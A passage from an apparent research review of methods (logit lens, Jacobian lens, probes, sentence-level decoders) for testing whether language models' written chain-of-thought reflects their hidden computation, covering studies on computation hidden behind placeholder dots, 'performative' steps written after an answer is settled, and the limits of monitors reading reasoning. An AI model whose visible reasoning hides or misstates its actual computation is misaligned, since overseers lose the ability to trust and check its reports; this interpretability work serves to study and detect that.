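and the J-lens outputs "dog". If the later layers changed nothing, $J_l$ would be the identity matrix and the two lenses would agree, as they nearly do in the last few layers of real models.

The Jacobian is averaged over prompts because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes what a hidden state generally makes the model likely to output with how the model uses that state in that context.

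Gurnee and colleagues mostly studied Anthropic's own Claude models. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to complete "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list at successively later layers. In another test, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. The output showed only the copied sentence, but halfway through the word "crookedly", the top words went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" at successively later layers, then switched to the rest of "crookedly" in the last layers.

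They also tested whether the model used these words. On the spider prompt, they swapped the J-lens direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts like this one, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time on Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's summary of the work, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares the readable contents to the small part of brain activity that people can consciously access. The readings don't depend on that comparison, and the paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

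The J-lens has several weaknesses:

- It only has directions for single tokens. A word like "photoperiodism", which *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives as an example, may be split into several pieces, and some abstract concepts may have no clear token at all.
- The output is a list without structure. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could all be on it without any sign of how they relate.
- In roughly the first third of the layers the readings are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers really contain nothing the model could put into words, or whether the averaged matrix fails to decode it.

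A word's absence from the list is also weak evidence that the information is absent. The part of a hidden state that a few J-lens directions can reconstruct never accounted for more than 10% of its variance, and the model seems to do some tasks without using that part. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in that part of the hidden state, Claude named the language as French but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

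The size of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens is less clear than the mathematics might suggest. Gurnee and colleagues themselves find the logit lens quite useful, though less reliable in earlier layers. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compared the two on Minerva-7B by counting the prompts on which each lens could detect a word that the model suppressed in its output. Between 61% and 94% of the way up the model, the J-lens detected the word on 25 prompts and the logit lens on 21. The paper acknowledges that a higher count isn't necessarily more accurate.

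*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) applies the J-lens to reasoning traces. It divides each trace into five equal phases and picks up to five informative words for each layer in each phase. But it fits the lens on 1,000 Wikipedia excerpts of at most 128 tokens each. Reasoning traces are often far longer and are written in a very different style, so a hidden state's average effect could be different in them.

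### Looking for the answer before the reasoning

If a model works out an answer while reading the question, a lens might reveal it before the model writes any reasoning. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, looked for such answers in Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open-weight chat model with 34 layers. MicroLens is a viewer that labels each cell in a grid of tokens and layers with its top word under either lens.

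In one prompt, Zahedi and colleagues asked for the capital of the country that contains the Sydney Opera House, and then told the model to reason in steps. At the question mark, before the model had read the instruction to reason in steps, the J-lens ranked "Canberra" first from layer 25 and the logit lens from layer 27. They chose a landmark outside the capital so that the correct answer wouldn't simply be the landmark's own city.

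They then ran 400 questions, 100 of each of four types, and kept the 258 that the model answered correctly. They counted an answer as readable if a lens ranked it first at any layer of any token before the reasoning began. This criterion is generous because a 30-token question has over 1,000 combinations of token and layer where a word might rank first by luck. As a control, they paired each question with a plausible wrong answer, such as Lisbon where the answer was Madrid, and counted how often the lens ranked that answer first. If a question had several wrong answers, they used the one the lens ranked highest.

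| Task type | Correct, out of 100 | Readable, logit lens | Readable, J-lens | Wrong answer readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval: one fact | 80 | 89% | 92% | at most 5% |
| Multi-hop: a fact about a celebrity's country of birth | 44 | 39% | 43% | at most 5% |
| Serial: deduction and tracking changes | 73 | 53% | 63% | at most 5% |
| Ordering: arranging objects from clues | 61 | 7% | 5% | 16–20% |

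The J-lens revealed answers slightly earlier, at a median of layer 24 for all three question types where answers were often readable. The logit lens medians were layer 25 for retrieval and serial questions and layer 26 for multi-hop questions. The gap between the lenses on multi-hop questions, 39% against 43%, is only two questions out of 44.

The ordering puzzles are the exception. The correct answer was in the top five for only 10% of them with the logit lens and 16% with the J-lens, and the wrong answer came first more often than the right one. The objects' names are all in the prompt, so the lenses may just have been picking up words from the question. The model seems to solve these puzzles while writing out the steps, as one would hope if the written reasoning helps produce the answer.

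I would be more careful with the other three types.

 

Keeping only correct answers may favour questions that the model can answer without writing any steps. For some multi-hop questions, the model may have memorised a shortcut from the first item to the last. Zahedi and colleagues also didn't alter any hidden states in this study, so they can't say whether the model used the early answer or worked it out again in the text.

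In another of their experiments, the J-lens reads "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and finds "Texas" both at "Dallas" and, in later layers, at the final token "is". Over 25 such questions about US cities, the state entered the J-lens's top five at the city token from a median of layer 7, against layer 22 for the logit lens. Swapping the state for another one at the city token produced the new state's capital for 92% of 40 pairs, while the same swap at the final token did so for at most 8%. The model therefore worked out the capital from the state at the city token, even though the state was also readable at the final token.

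Place names are also a favourable case. At a country's own token, the J-lens ranked the country first or second from layer 1. It ranked words from antonym and translation tasks only about 200th at their own tokens in layer 4, and words with many dictionary senses ranked lower. Zahedi and colleagues suspect that the averaging causes this, because it keeps only what a word does consistently across contexts.

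### Steps hidden behind placeholder tokens

Lenses would be most valuable when the trace contains no reasoning. *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Bharadwaj, 2024) reports that when placeholders replace the written steps, the model still encodes them, mainly in its early layers. Pan and colleagues cite this paper but claim more broadly that the deeper layers encode the steps and that a logit lens can recover them.

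*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau and Merrill, 2024) showed that transformers could solve two hard algorithmic tasks by writing dots in place of a chain of thought, though only after specific and dense training. Bharadwaj built on this work by training a four-layer model with 34 million parameters from scratch on a similar task. The model gets seven groups of digits and has to decide whether any three of them sum to a multiple of 10 in every position. For example, 75, 22 and 13 qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10. Some training sequences contained the written-out sums, and others had dots instead.

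In layers 1 and 2, the logit lens at the dots mostly showed numbers from the missing steps. Dots started to appear among the top predictions in layer 3. By layer 4, the last, the dot ranked first, often with the number second. Bharadwaj could recover the steps by taking the highest-ranked token that wasn't a dot, and suggests that the model computes the steps in its early layers and then overwrites the results to produce the expected format.

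The number in second place may only be what the model would have written in a sequence without dots, since it had also learned to write the steps out. Bharadwaj also notes that later steps in these written chains depend on the results of earlier ones, which doesn't suit the parallel computation that dots allow. The recovered steps may therefore not be how the model reached its answer.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) provides stronger evidence from two very large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Nobody had trained these models to use dots, but putting dots or counting sequences between the question and the answer still improved accuracy. DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations, but only from 21% to 24% on sums of two facts, such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon.

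In the two-fact sums, the logit lens showed the first number at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the total in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek got the sum wrong, the two numbers usually still appeared but the total did not. This showed something the dots alone could not, that the model had retrieved the facts but failed to add them.

In the systems of equations, the intermediate values appeared across the dots in the same layer order as when the model answered without dots. Brauer and colleagues describe this as the model's ordinary single pass spread over more positions. That fits the view that dots add room for parallel computation but little sequential depth. With written reasoning, each value instead appeared just before the model wrote it.

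To test whether the model used the information stored at the dots, the researchers replaced the attention data there with data from a run on another question. Each question required adding a given number to one retrieved fact. After the replacement, the other question's answer rose from a typical rank of 96 to 11, but the model gave that answer only 13% of the time. So the dots carry information that affects the answer.

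Brauer and colleagues also built a procedure that needs no labels. It applies the logit lens at every dot in the upper half of the layers and subtracts each token's average probability across examples, which removes words that the lens always favours. It then adds up the scores over positions and layers and keeps the top 50 tokens. Finally, a separate language model, the judge, reads this list and names the values it thinks the model was working with. For DeepSeek V3, the procedure recovered the hidden values this often on questions the model got right:

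| Task | In the top two tokens, no judge | In the judge's top two guesses (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a given number | 84.8% | 94.3% |
| Two facts, both recovered | 35.2% | 82.3% |
| Last letter of an unnamed city or element | 66.9% | 92.7% |
| System of equations | 82.1% | 82.6% |

A Jacobian lens fitted to DeepSeek V3 had accuracies within 2 points of the logit lens's on the two-fact sums. All of these tasks have an intermediate value with a short name, and nobody was trying to hide it. An intention to deceive, or a computation that training has shaped to look harmless, could be much harder to recover.

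### Descriptions in sentences

The judge works from a list of words, but other methods give a language model the hidden state itself and have the model describe it. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) does this with activation patching. The researcher writes a second prompt that calls for a description of a placeholder word, replaces the hidden state at that word with the one under study, and lets the model continue. The method requires no training, and the description can be longer than one token.

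Pan and colleagues describe two studies that used Patchscopes on two-step questions. Biran and colleagues found that early layers identify the intermediate item and later layers use it. They also found that many errors occur because the model identifies the item too late, which they checked by copying hidden states from later layers back into earlier ones. Brauer and colleagues report that this corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. Yang and colleagues separated questions on which the model forms the intermediate item from those it answers by a direct association. Performance fell by nearly a factor of three once they removed these shortcuts.

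LatentQA and activation oracles train a language model to take hidden states as input and answer questions about them in plain language. A researcher could then ask what the model being studied is planning without training a probe for plans. Natural-language autoencoders, a newer approach, turn a hidden state into text and then try to rebuild the hidden state from that text alone. Gurnee and colleagues note that such methods can express relationships that a list of tokens can't, but that they require much more compute and may produce descriptions with no basis in the hidden state.

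A language model used to decode hidden states will produce a fluent answer whatever vector it receives. As with an overly powerful probe, even a correct answer may come from the decoder's own computation rather than the original model's. If the hidden state reveals that the question is about tungsten and carbon, a capable decoder can work out their atomic numbers, 74 and 6, and the sum, 80, whether or not the original model did.

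An autoencoder has a built-in check, because a description that leaves out too much will make the reconstruction worse. But text that mostly restates the prompt might also allow a decent reconstruction, and one invented detail may barely worsen it. A stricter test for any decoder is to ask about something only the hidden state could supply, such as a secret the experimenter trained into the model and kept out of the prompt. The experimenter can also change the hidden state in the way the description implies and check whether the model's behavior changes accordingly.

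Brauer and colleagues ran controls of this sort on their judge, which never saw the original question. When they shuffled the token lists between examples, it succeeded only about 1% of the time. When they left only the numbers in the lists for DeepSeek's two-fact sums, its success rate fell from 82.3% to 36.4%, so it had relied heavily on words such as the names of elements. When they instead kept the words and replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, the rate was 39.2%, which they take as evidence that the judge mostly selects from numbers that are in the list.

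But 39.2% is high for numbers that are no longer there. The judge presumably supplied the atomic numbers itself, based on the element names. The systems of equations had nonsense variable names and random numbers, which gave the judge no such context, and there it added almost nothing to the logit lens.

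## Matching hidden states to written steps

A probe run along a trace gives a curve, whereas the text has only statements that appear at particular points. To find out whether the answer was decodable before the model wrote it, a researcher has to put the two on one timeline:

1. Divide the trace into steps.
2. Choose the hidden state, or combination of hidden states, that stands for each step.
3. Label each step by whether the text so far has disclosed the target, such as the final answer.
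4. Run the probe at the same points.
5. Find the first step at which the probe's output reaches a threshold, and compare it with the first step at which the text disclosed the target.

Each of these choices can change the result, and some can reverse which came first.

### Where a step begins and ends

Most researchers split a trace wherever the model leaves a blank line. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) calls this a commonly accepted default but acknowledges that few people have tested it.

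*Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) tested whether the reasoning moves on to something new at blank lines, using 200 blank lines from each of two datasets and a vote among three language models. It did at 33.5% of the blank lines in one dataset and 28.0% in the other, compared with 2.5% and 1.0% of points inside a paragraph. So the reasoning rarely changes direction within a paragraph, but the same thought continues across about two-thirds of paragraph breaks.

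Sentences are more likely than paragraphs to contain only one kind of thinking, but each trace has more of them. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) classified the paragraphs and sentences of 100 traces by the kind of thinking they contained. It found only one kind in 89.0% of sentences, compared with 73.2% of paragraphs. Traces averaged 182.3 sentences and 111.7 paragraphs.

Sentences also give better time resolution than paragraphs. If an answer appears at the start of a long paragraph and the probe reads the hidden state only at the end, we can't tell whether the written answer or its encoding in the hidden state came first within that paragraph. However, *TRACES* (2026) points out that one step of a mathematical argument often takes several sentences, and it finds no consensus on what a step is.

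Splitting at blank lines can break up a single step, because some models put blank lines inside code or between lines of algebra. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) therefore splits the text only where a blank line follows the end of a sentence. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) ignores layout and splits at words and phrases that often signal a correction or a new approach.

Some tasks provide a more natural unit, the symbolic step. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) probes for the number of brackets still open after each step of a bracket-matching task, and for the type of operation at each step of an arithmetic problem. These steps have exact labels, so a researcher can specify what a hidden state should contain at each one. Such steps exist only in tasks with a known structure, and the researcher still has to locate them in the text, usually by pattern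 matching.

### Which hidden state stands for a step

The simplest way to match a hidden state to a written step is to use the one at the step's last token, where attention can draw on the whole step. But that token is often a full stop or a line break, where the hidden state also carries information about the next words. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) treats the answer a model is about to mention and the answer it will finally give as separate targets.

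The alternative is to pool the hidden states, usually by averaging them. For a linear probe, averaging the states of a step with $n$ tokens is the same as averaging the scores:

$$w^\top\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} x_s\Big) + b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\big(w^\top x_s + b\big)$$

Averaging a probe's scores over a step can hide a result that is decodable at only a few tokens. Suppose a step has 20 tokens, and the probe's score is −1 at the first 18 and +4 at the last two. The last token alone gives a probability of 98%, but the average score is −0.5, which gives only 38%. Averaging would be the better choice if the scores were noisy and the evidence were spread evenly over the step. A running average over all the steps so far is riskier for timing, because low scores from early steps make it reach a threshold later.

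*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) used a probe to predict whether a trace will succeed, and compared ways of combining its scores across steps. The mean over all steps had an AUC of 0.827, the maximum 0.800, and the first step alone 0.787. The 95% confidence interval for the maximum, 0.696 to 0.883, includes the other two values, so there is little reason to prefer one method over another.

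### When the text has disclosed the answer

The usual way to check whether the model has disclosed its answer is to search the text so far for that answer. This is easy to run and repeatable, but it can't distinguish a conclusion from a passing mention. "Maybe it's 12, but let me check" counts as disclosure if the answer turns out to be 12. On a multiple-choice question, a model may name every option while working through them. Counting such mentions dates the written conclusion too early, which hides cases where the probe detected the answer before the model wrote its conclusion.

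A text monitor can check whether the trace has reached a conclusion, but its errors affect the measured gap between the hidden states and the text. If the monitor fails to detect an obvious conclusion, the hidden states appear further ahead of the text than they are.

Comparing a probe with a string search may also be unfair, because only the probe has been trained on labelled examples. *Hidden Error Awareness* addressed this by training a classifier on word counts from the first step to predict the same label as its probe. The classifier's AUC was 0.197 lower than the probe's, though a stronger text classifier might have closed some of that gap.

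### Thresholds and lags

Suppose a trace has six steps, and the final answer first appears in the text at step 5. The last row of the table gives the same readings, corrected for overconfidence.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in the text so far | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Probe's probability | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| After correction | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

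Write $p_t$ for the probe's probability at step $t$ and $\tau$ for the threshold. The probe's lead over the text is

$$\text{lead}(\tau) = t_{\text{text}} - \min\{t : p_t \ge \tau\}$$

With a threshold of 0.8, the probe identifies the answer at step 3, two steps before it appears in the text. With a threshold of 0.9, the probe identifies it at step 5, the same step as the text, and with 0.95, at step 6. Only the threshold differs between these results; the model is the same. If the probe reads the end of step 5, the answer is already in the text by then, so even the 0.9 result puts the probe slightly behind the text.

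People often choose a threshold of 0.8 or 0.9 because it sounds confident, but how often the probe is right at that probability depends on its calibration. When a calibrated probe gives a probability of 0.8, it is right about 80% of the time. Many classifiers are overconfident, and one common correction is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a constant fitted on held-out data. If that constant is 2, the example's probabilities become those in the last row, and the probe first reaches 0.8 at step 6, which turns its two-step lead into a one-step lag.

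The correction keeps the readings in the same order, so the probe's AUC is unchanged, and a high AUC doesn't justify any particular threshold. Calibration on the whole dataset may not be enough either, because a probe can be overconfident early in traces and underconfident late, with the errors cancelling overall. Early readings matter most for lags, so it makes sense to check calibration separately for early, middle and late steps.

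Even a well-calibrated probe doesn't determine which threshold to use, so researchers should report the lag at several thresholds. In the example, the probe leads by two steps at any threshold above 0.35 and up to 0.82, but the lead vanishes above 0.85. The answer therefore became fairly decodable at step 3 and almost certain only once the text contained it, which the lag at a single threshold would not show. It also helps to report how many traces never reach the threshold, how often an option that the model rejected would reach it, and whether the probability stays above it afterwards.

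### A step-level study of nine models

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared internal and written timing in nine open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They used seven benchmarks covering mathematics, logic, planning, science and general knowledge. Their program split the traces at line breaks, sentence ends and words such as "therefore". Its step count was within one of the human annotators' count for 91.1% of 350 traces.

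At each step boundary, they used the logit lens to read the probability of the correct answer's token. They counted the model as committed if that probability was above 0.3, and the text as having reached the answer if the correct answer had appeared anywhere so far. Their main measure was the share of steps where both conditions held or neither did.

With a threshold of 0.8, the probe and the text agree at steps 1, 2, 5 and 6 of the invented trace, or 67%. Agreement would also have been 67% if the text had been two steps ahead of the probe instead. Low agreement therefore shows that the two differ in timing, but not which one is ahead.

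Agreement averaged 61.9% and varied more between benchmarks than between models. It ranged from 91.4% for Llama 3.1 8B on the logic benchmark PrOntoQA to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, which involves finding paths through a graph.

Li and colleagues varied the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5, and the average moved by less than 0.3 points. This check is appropriate, but it doesn't cover the stricter thresholds that would usually count as commitment. The averages in the check were also about 56%, compared with about 63% for the same eight models in the main results, so the two analyses must differ in something other than the threshold.

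Using the correct answer instead of the model's own final answer can also inflate agreement. When a model gets a question wrong, the correct answer may never appear in either the text or the lens readings, so both labels stay at "no" throughout, which counts as perfect agreement.

They then sorted 168,302 mismatches into overlapping categories:

| Category | What the detector looks for | Share |
|---|---|---|
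| Confabulated step | Lens probability changes by less than 0.02 from one step to the next | 58.0% |
| Hidden reasoning | Large change in the lens probability, no change in the text's label | 19.9% |
| Contradictory state | Confident disagreement between lens and text | 15.5% |
| Silent error correction | Disagreement that ends without a written correction | 5.2% |
| Premature convergence | Lens at least two steps ahead of the text | 1.4% |

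Li and colleagues interpret the 58.0% as text that a model writes after it has settled on an answer, but the detector also counts a step as confabulated when the answer is already in the text and the lens probability stays flat near zero. An estimated 85.4% of the confabulated steps came from traces where the lens was not two or more steps ahead. On the knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro, where the answer tended to appear in the text before it appeared in the lens readings, the figure was 99.4%. For Gemma 3 27B, whose design compresses its output probabilities, all 5,880 mismatches were classified as confabulated.

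Other tests further support the interpretation. In a sample of 1,704 confabulated steps from 314 traces, the lens probability stayed above 0.3 throughout and averaged 0.85, so the model had probably settled on an answer at those steps. The sample covers less than 2% of confabulated steps, though Li and colleagues describe it as representative.

They also cut 2,088 traces at a confabulated step and made the model answer. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than after a cut at a random step, and 2.8 points higher than after a cut within two steps of the confabulated one. But they had picked the confabulated step with the highest probability on the correct answer, and that selection alone would raise accuracy. The advantage over nearby cuts was 8.0 points on logical deduction and about zero on the harder mathematics and science questions.

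In another 1,733 traces, the researchers kept the length the same and replaced the text of a confabulated step with text from a different trace. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, compared with about 2 points when they replaced some other step. This is the most direct evidence that the model makes little use of confabulated steps, although replacing almost any single step did little harm.

To check whether the model uses the information the lens reads, the researchers removed the answer token's direction from the hidden states. On ProsQA, this switched the largest reasoning model's answers between right and wrong in up to 55% of cases, but that figure comes from only 20 questions and the most effective of four strengths. Some of the outputs were repeated fragments of the answer word, so part of the effect comes from general damage to the model's ability to produce coherent text.

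The models included three Qwen2.5 models and versions of them trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. That training had no consistent effect on agreement, which fell by 10.6 points in the 32-billion-parameter model, rose by 5.6 in the 14-billion model and barely changed in the 7-billion model. Without MMLU-Pro, the 32-billion model's drop shrinks to 1.2 points.

The abstract also reports that agreement tends to be lower where written reasoning improves accuracy most, with a correlation of −0.42. The correlation is +0.09 when ProsQA is excluded. Models almost never succeed on ProsQA without a chain of thought, so their answers there are probably not settled before the reasoning begins.

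### Percentages and events

Li and colleagues compared labels step by step within each trace. Averaging many traces by relative position can make sudden changes look gradual.

Take five traces in which the probability of the final answer jumps from 0.25 to 0.95 in a single step. The jumps come 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the way through. Averaged by percentage, the curves give:

| Position in the trace | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
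|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

The average climbs steadily, although no trace did. A reader might conclude that the model grows more confident as it works through the problem.

The remedy is to line the traces up on an event, such as the first mention of a result, and average the readings at each number of steps before it. If the probe's reading jumps shortly before each mention, the average will show a jump too. The event should come from the text. Even a curve of pure noise has a largest rise, so lining up each curve on its own largest rise would produce a jump in the average regardless. Event alignment also drops traces in which the event never happens, and the averages for many steps before the event include only traces in which the event comes late enough.

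### Can a probe tell how far along a trace is?

Percentages carry another risk, because hidden states contain information about position. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) wanted to give users a progress bar for long reasoning. They generated traces for 25,175 mathematics questions with three small models, divided each trace into ten equal parts, and trained linear probes to predict which part a single hidden state came from. They set aside traces longer than 16,000 tokens for a separate test.

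| Model | Accuracy, up to 16,000 tokens | Accuracy, longer traces |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 30.7% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30.1% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.9% | 21.2% |

These figures are for probes on a middle layer, and guessing would give 10%. The best probe missed by an average of 1.1 parts, or about 11% of the trace.

The result doesn't establish that the model tracks how much of the problem remains, because the labels are each token's position divided by the trace's length. If a hidden state encodes that a token is about the 3,000th, and most traces run to about 6,000 tokens, a probe can predict "halfway" without any information about the reasoning. Such a probe would be expected to show the same drop on longer traces. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues caution that their result may partly reflect position and typical length.

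On new mathematics problems, predicting DeepScaleR's progress through its reasoning from the token count and the average trace length gave an error of 18.5 points, compared with 15.7 for the best probe. For Qwen3-0.6B, the errors were 23.7 and 19.2. The probes' lower errors mean they probably detected something more than length, but the length-based predictions came close.

They also fine-tuned the models to write progress estimates into their own traces. The best version, based on Qwen3-4B, had an average error of 16.1 points on mathematics. Always answering 50% would give an error of about 25 points if the estimates were spread evenly over the trace. On a set of puzzles without arithmetic, its error was 15.7 points, compared with 6.1 for a formula that used only the token count and the median length of each task's traces.

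Some of the error is unavoidable because the percentage isn't fixed until the trace is finished, so two identical hidden states can end up at different percentages. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues continued 3,000 partial traces from each model eight times each. For the same partial trace, the percentages implied by the continuations differed from their average by 2.7 points for Qwen3-4B and 6.5 for Qwen3-0.6B.

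In almost any study of this kind, a probe can appear to detect a reasoning state when it is actually detecting position. For example, a probe trained to detect that the model has decided can succeed by detecting that a step is late in the trace. Mehrafarin and Konstas's control, which shuffled labels within each position, can reveal this problem. Researchers can also report how well position and length predict the label without hidden states.

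### Measuring which steps matter

Both the probe and the text are indirect evidence of when the outcome was settled. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this by sampling. They stopped a trace before each step and let the model continue from there 50 times. The share of continuations that reached the original final answer is the value of that point. A step's importance, which they call its advantage, is the change in value it brings:

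$$A_t = V(\text{text up to and including step } t) - V(\text{text before step } t)$$

They took 180 questions from six mathematics benchmarks and generated ten responses to each with three Qwen3 models, with extended "thinking" switched off. They also studied the smallest model on three of the benchmarks with thinking switched on. They treated each paragraph of a response as one step.

Fifty continuations give a noisy estimate. In the worst case, comparing two neighbouring positions can reliably detect only a change of about 28 percentage points, and detecting a change of 10 points would take about 392 continuations at each position. Du and colleagues therefore looked for stretches where the value stays roughly constant, pooled the continuations within each stretch, and labelled a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that the value changed by more than 10 points there. When they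 repeated the analysis on half the continuations, 97–99% of the labelled steps held up in the other half, compared with only 10–36% when they tested each step separately.

Only 1.8% of the steps in the smallest model's test responses were consequential, and such steps were even rarer with thinking switched on. They were also hard to recognise. In one geometry problem, two steps began with "Alternatively, maybe" and suggested a possible mistake. One left the value unchanged, while the other identified a sign error and raised the value from about 52% to 94%.

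These curves climb suddenly in some responses and gradually in others. When models without thinking reached a wrong answer, the curve climbed suddenly in 48–56% of responses, with a single step accounting for at least half the climb, and gradually in 39–46%. With thinking on, it climbed suddenly in 24% and gradually in 59%. However, the method assumes that values change in jumps, and up to 13% of the thinking traces showed signs of a steady slope, where the label could fall on an arbitrary step.

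The value can be high before the model has the answer. A model that reliably computes 17 × 6 + 5 will reach 107 from almost any starting point, so the value is near 100% before it has multiplied anything. Every step then has an advantage near zero, even the necessary ones, because the model would write an equivalent step if it were stopped and had to continue without that one. Forced answering tests what the model would answer now, while these continuations show what it would answer after more reasoning, so a probe may agree with only one of them.

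Du and colleagues also applied this measure to the hint test, using 100 questions about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. Without a hint, 58% of the smallest model's responses contained a consequential step. When a sentence giving an expert's opinion was added, only 15% did, so the outcome was mostly fixed before the reasoning began.

Finally, they tested whether a reader could pick out the consequential steps from the text. They gave language models the question, the answer and the full response, and asked them to rate each step. To set a ceiling, they measured how well half the continuations predicted labels from the other half. The best untrained judge scored about a ninth of that ceiling on questions from the same benchmarks.

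Training on the measured values helped, but mainly for responses that ended in a wrong answer. Among the 0.5% of steps that the stronger trained models ranked highest, 55–60% were consequential in wrong responses, close to the ceiling. In correct responses, the share was 8–16%, against a ceiling of 72%. Du and colleagues suggest that wrong responses may be easier partly because the deciding step is often the one that states the final answer. A researcher who lines up traces on a "key step" chosen by reading would therefore often pick a step that changed nothing.

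## Tracking intermediate results when the correct steps are known

Du and colleagues had to sample 50 continuations before every paragraph to find out which steps mattered. Researchers who use synthetic arithmetic and logic problems already know which steps matter because they write the problems themselves. If the model needs the value of B to work out A, researchers can train a probe for B at every token and layer and see where it begins to succeed. They can also generate thousands of problems with the same layout, so that the tenth token has the same role in all of them.

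### An arithmetic problem, token by token

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, tested nine open-weight models with 3 to 34 billion parameters on such problems. They asked whether a model works out the answer while reading the problem and then writes steps to match, or works out the answer as it writes. A 2024 version of the paper was titled *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*

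One of their problems is "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The prompt includes three solved examples with the same layout, and the model continues in the same style:

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, B = 5, A = 1 + B, A = 1 + 5, A = 6

The actual problems vary the letters and digits and mix addition and subtraction, but every value is a single digit. The models solved nearly all of them.

Kudo and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each combination of token position, layer and variable. For Qwen2.5-7B, this one layout takes close to 3,000 probes. Each probe picks one of the ten digits. It trains on 10,000 problems and is scored on 2,000 others that share no equation with them. A variable $v$ counts as decodable from the first position where the best layer's accuracy exceeds 90%:

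$$t^*(v) = \min\{t : \max_l \text{acc}(t, l, v) > 0.9\}$$

Picking the best layer on the test set does little harm here, because with 2,000 problems an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of only about 0.7 points. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

| Problem | Value | Best accuracy before the chain | Equation where accuracy first exceeds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 + B, B = 2; A = ? | B | 100% | "B = 2", in the prompt |
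| | A | 35.8% | "A = 3" |
| A = 2 + 3, B = 1 + A; B = ? | A | 49.2% | "A = 5" |
| | B | 21.6% | "B = 6" |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ? | B | 50.5% | "B = 5" |
| | A | 17.9% | "A = 6" |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5; A = ? | B | 47.7% | "B = 5" |
| | A | 17.2% | "A = 6" |
| | C (not needed) | 43.7% | never |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2; A = ? | C | 50.6% | "C = 3" |
| | B | 22.6% | "B = 5" |
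| | A | 18.1% | "A = 6" |

The values the model had to calculate did not become decodable until the equations that state them. All nine models showed this pattern on the third problem. Giving the model 50 examples with mixed layouts instead of three matching ones made no difference on the fourth problem.

In the third problem, the probe for B passes 90% at position 16 of the chain, and the "5" is at position 17. The model uses the hidden state at position 16 to choose the token at position 17, so B becomes decodable at the last possible position.

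Before the chain begins, the probes for A in the third problem probably do no better than guessing. In five of the nine models, their best accuracy was exactly 17.8%, which looks like the score for always predicting the most common digit. The results for B are less clear, with accuracies from 28.9% to 67.4% across models. The model could have partly computed the sum, but the probe could also be doing some of the addition itself. Suppose a hidden state encodes the digits $a$ and $b$, and the probe gives each candidate digit $d$ the score $d(a+b) - d^2/2$. A linear probe can learn this score because it is linear in $a$ and $b$. If $a=2$ and $b=3$, the candidates 4, 5 and 6 score 12, 12.5 and 12, so the probe outputs 5. The same weights would fail on subtraction, so this might explain an accuracy near 50% but not one near 100%.

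Kudo and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't work out C because C isn't needed for the answer. But the value of C never appears in the chain either. In these problems the model writes every value needed for the answer, so the probes can't distinguish a needed value from one about to be written. Before the chain, C was nearly as decodable as B (43.7% against 47.7%), so there is little sign that the model was already ignoring it.

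Researchers can also use the probes to trace mistakes. When Llama 3.2 3B gave a wrong value for B, the correct value had often been the probe's top prediction a few tokens earlier. Kudo and colleagues don't know why the model then failed to output it.

### Which equations the answer depends on

Kudo and colleagues tested which hidden states the model uses by applying activation patching to pairs of problems with different answers. Each patch covered one equation and four layers, and they counted how often the model then gave the other problem's answer. They kept the text of the chain fixed and let the model produce only the token under study.

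In Qwen2.5-7B, each result depended only on recent equations. Replacing "B = 2 + 3" in the chain changed the 5 in "B = 5", but replacing the same equation in the prompt had almost no effect. The 5 in "A = 1 + 5" depended on "B = 5", and the final answer depended on the last part of the chain. Some other model families also depended weakly on the prompt.

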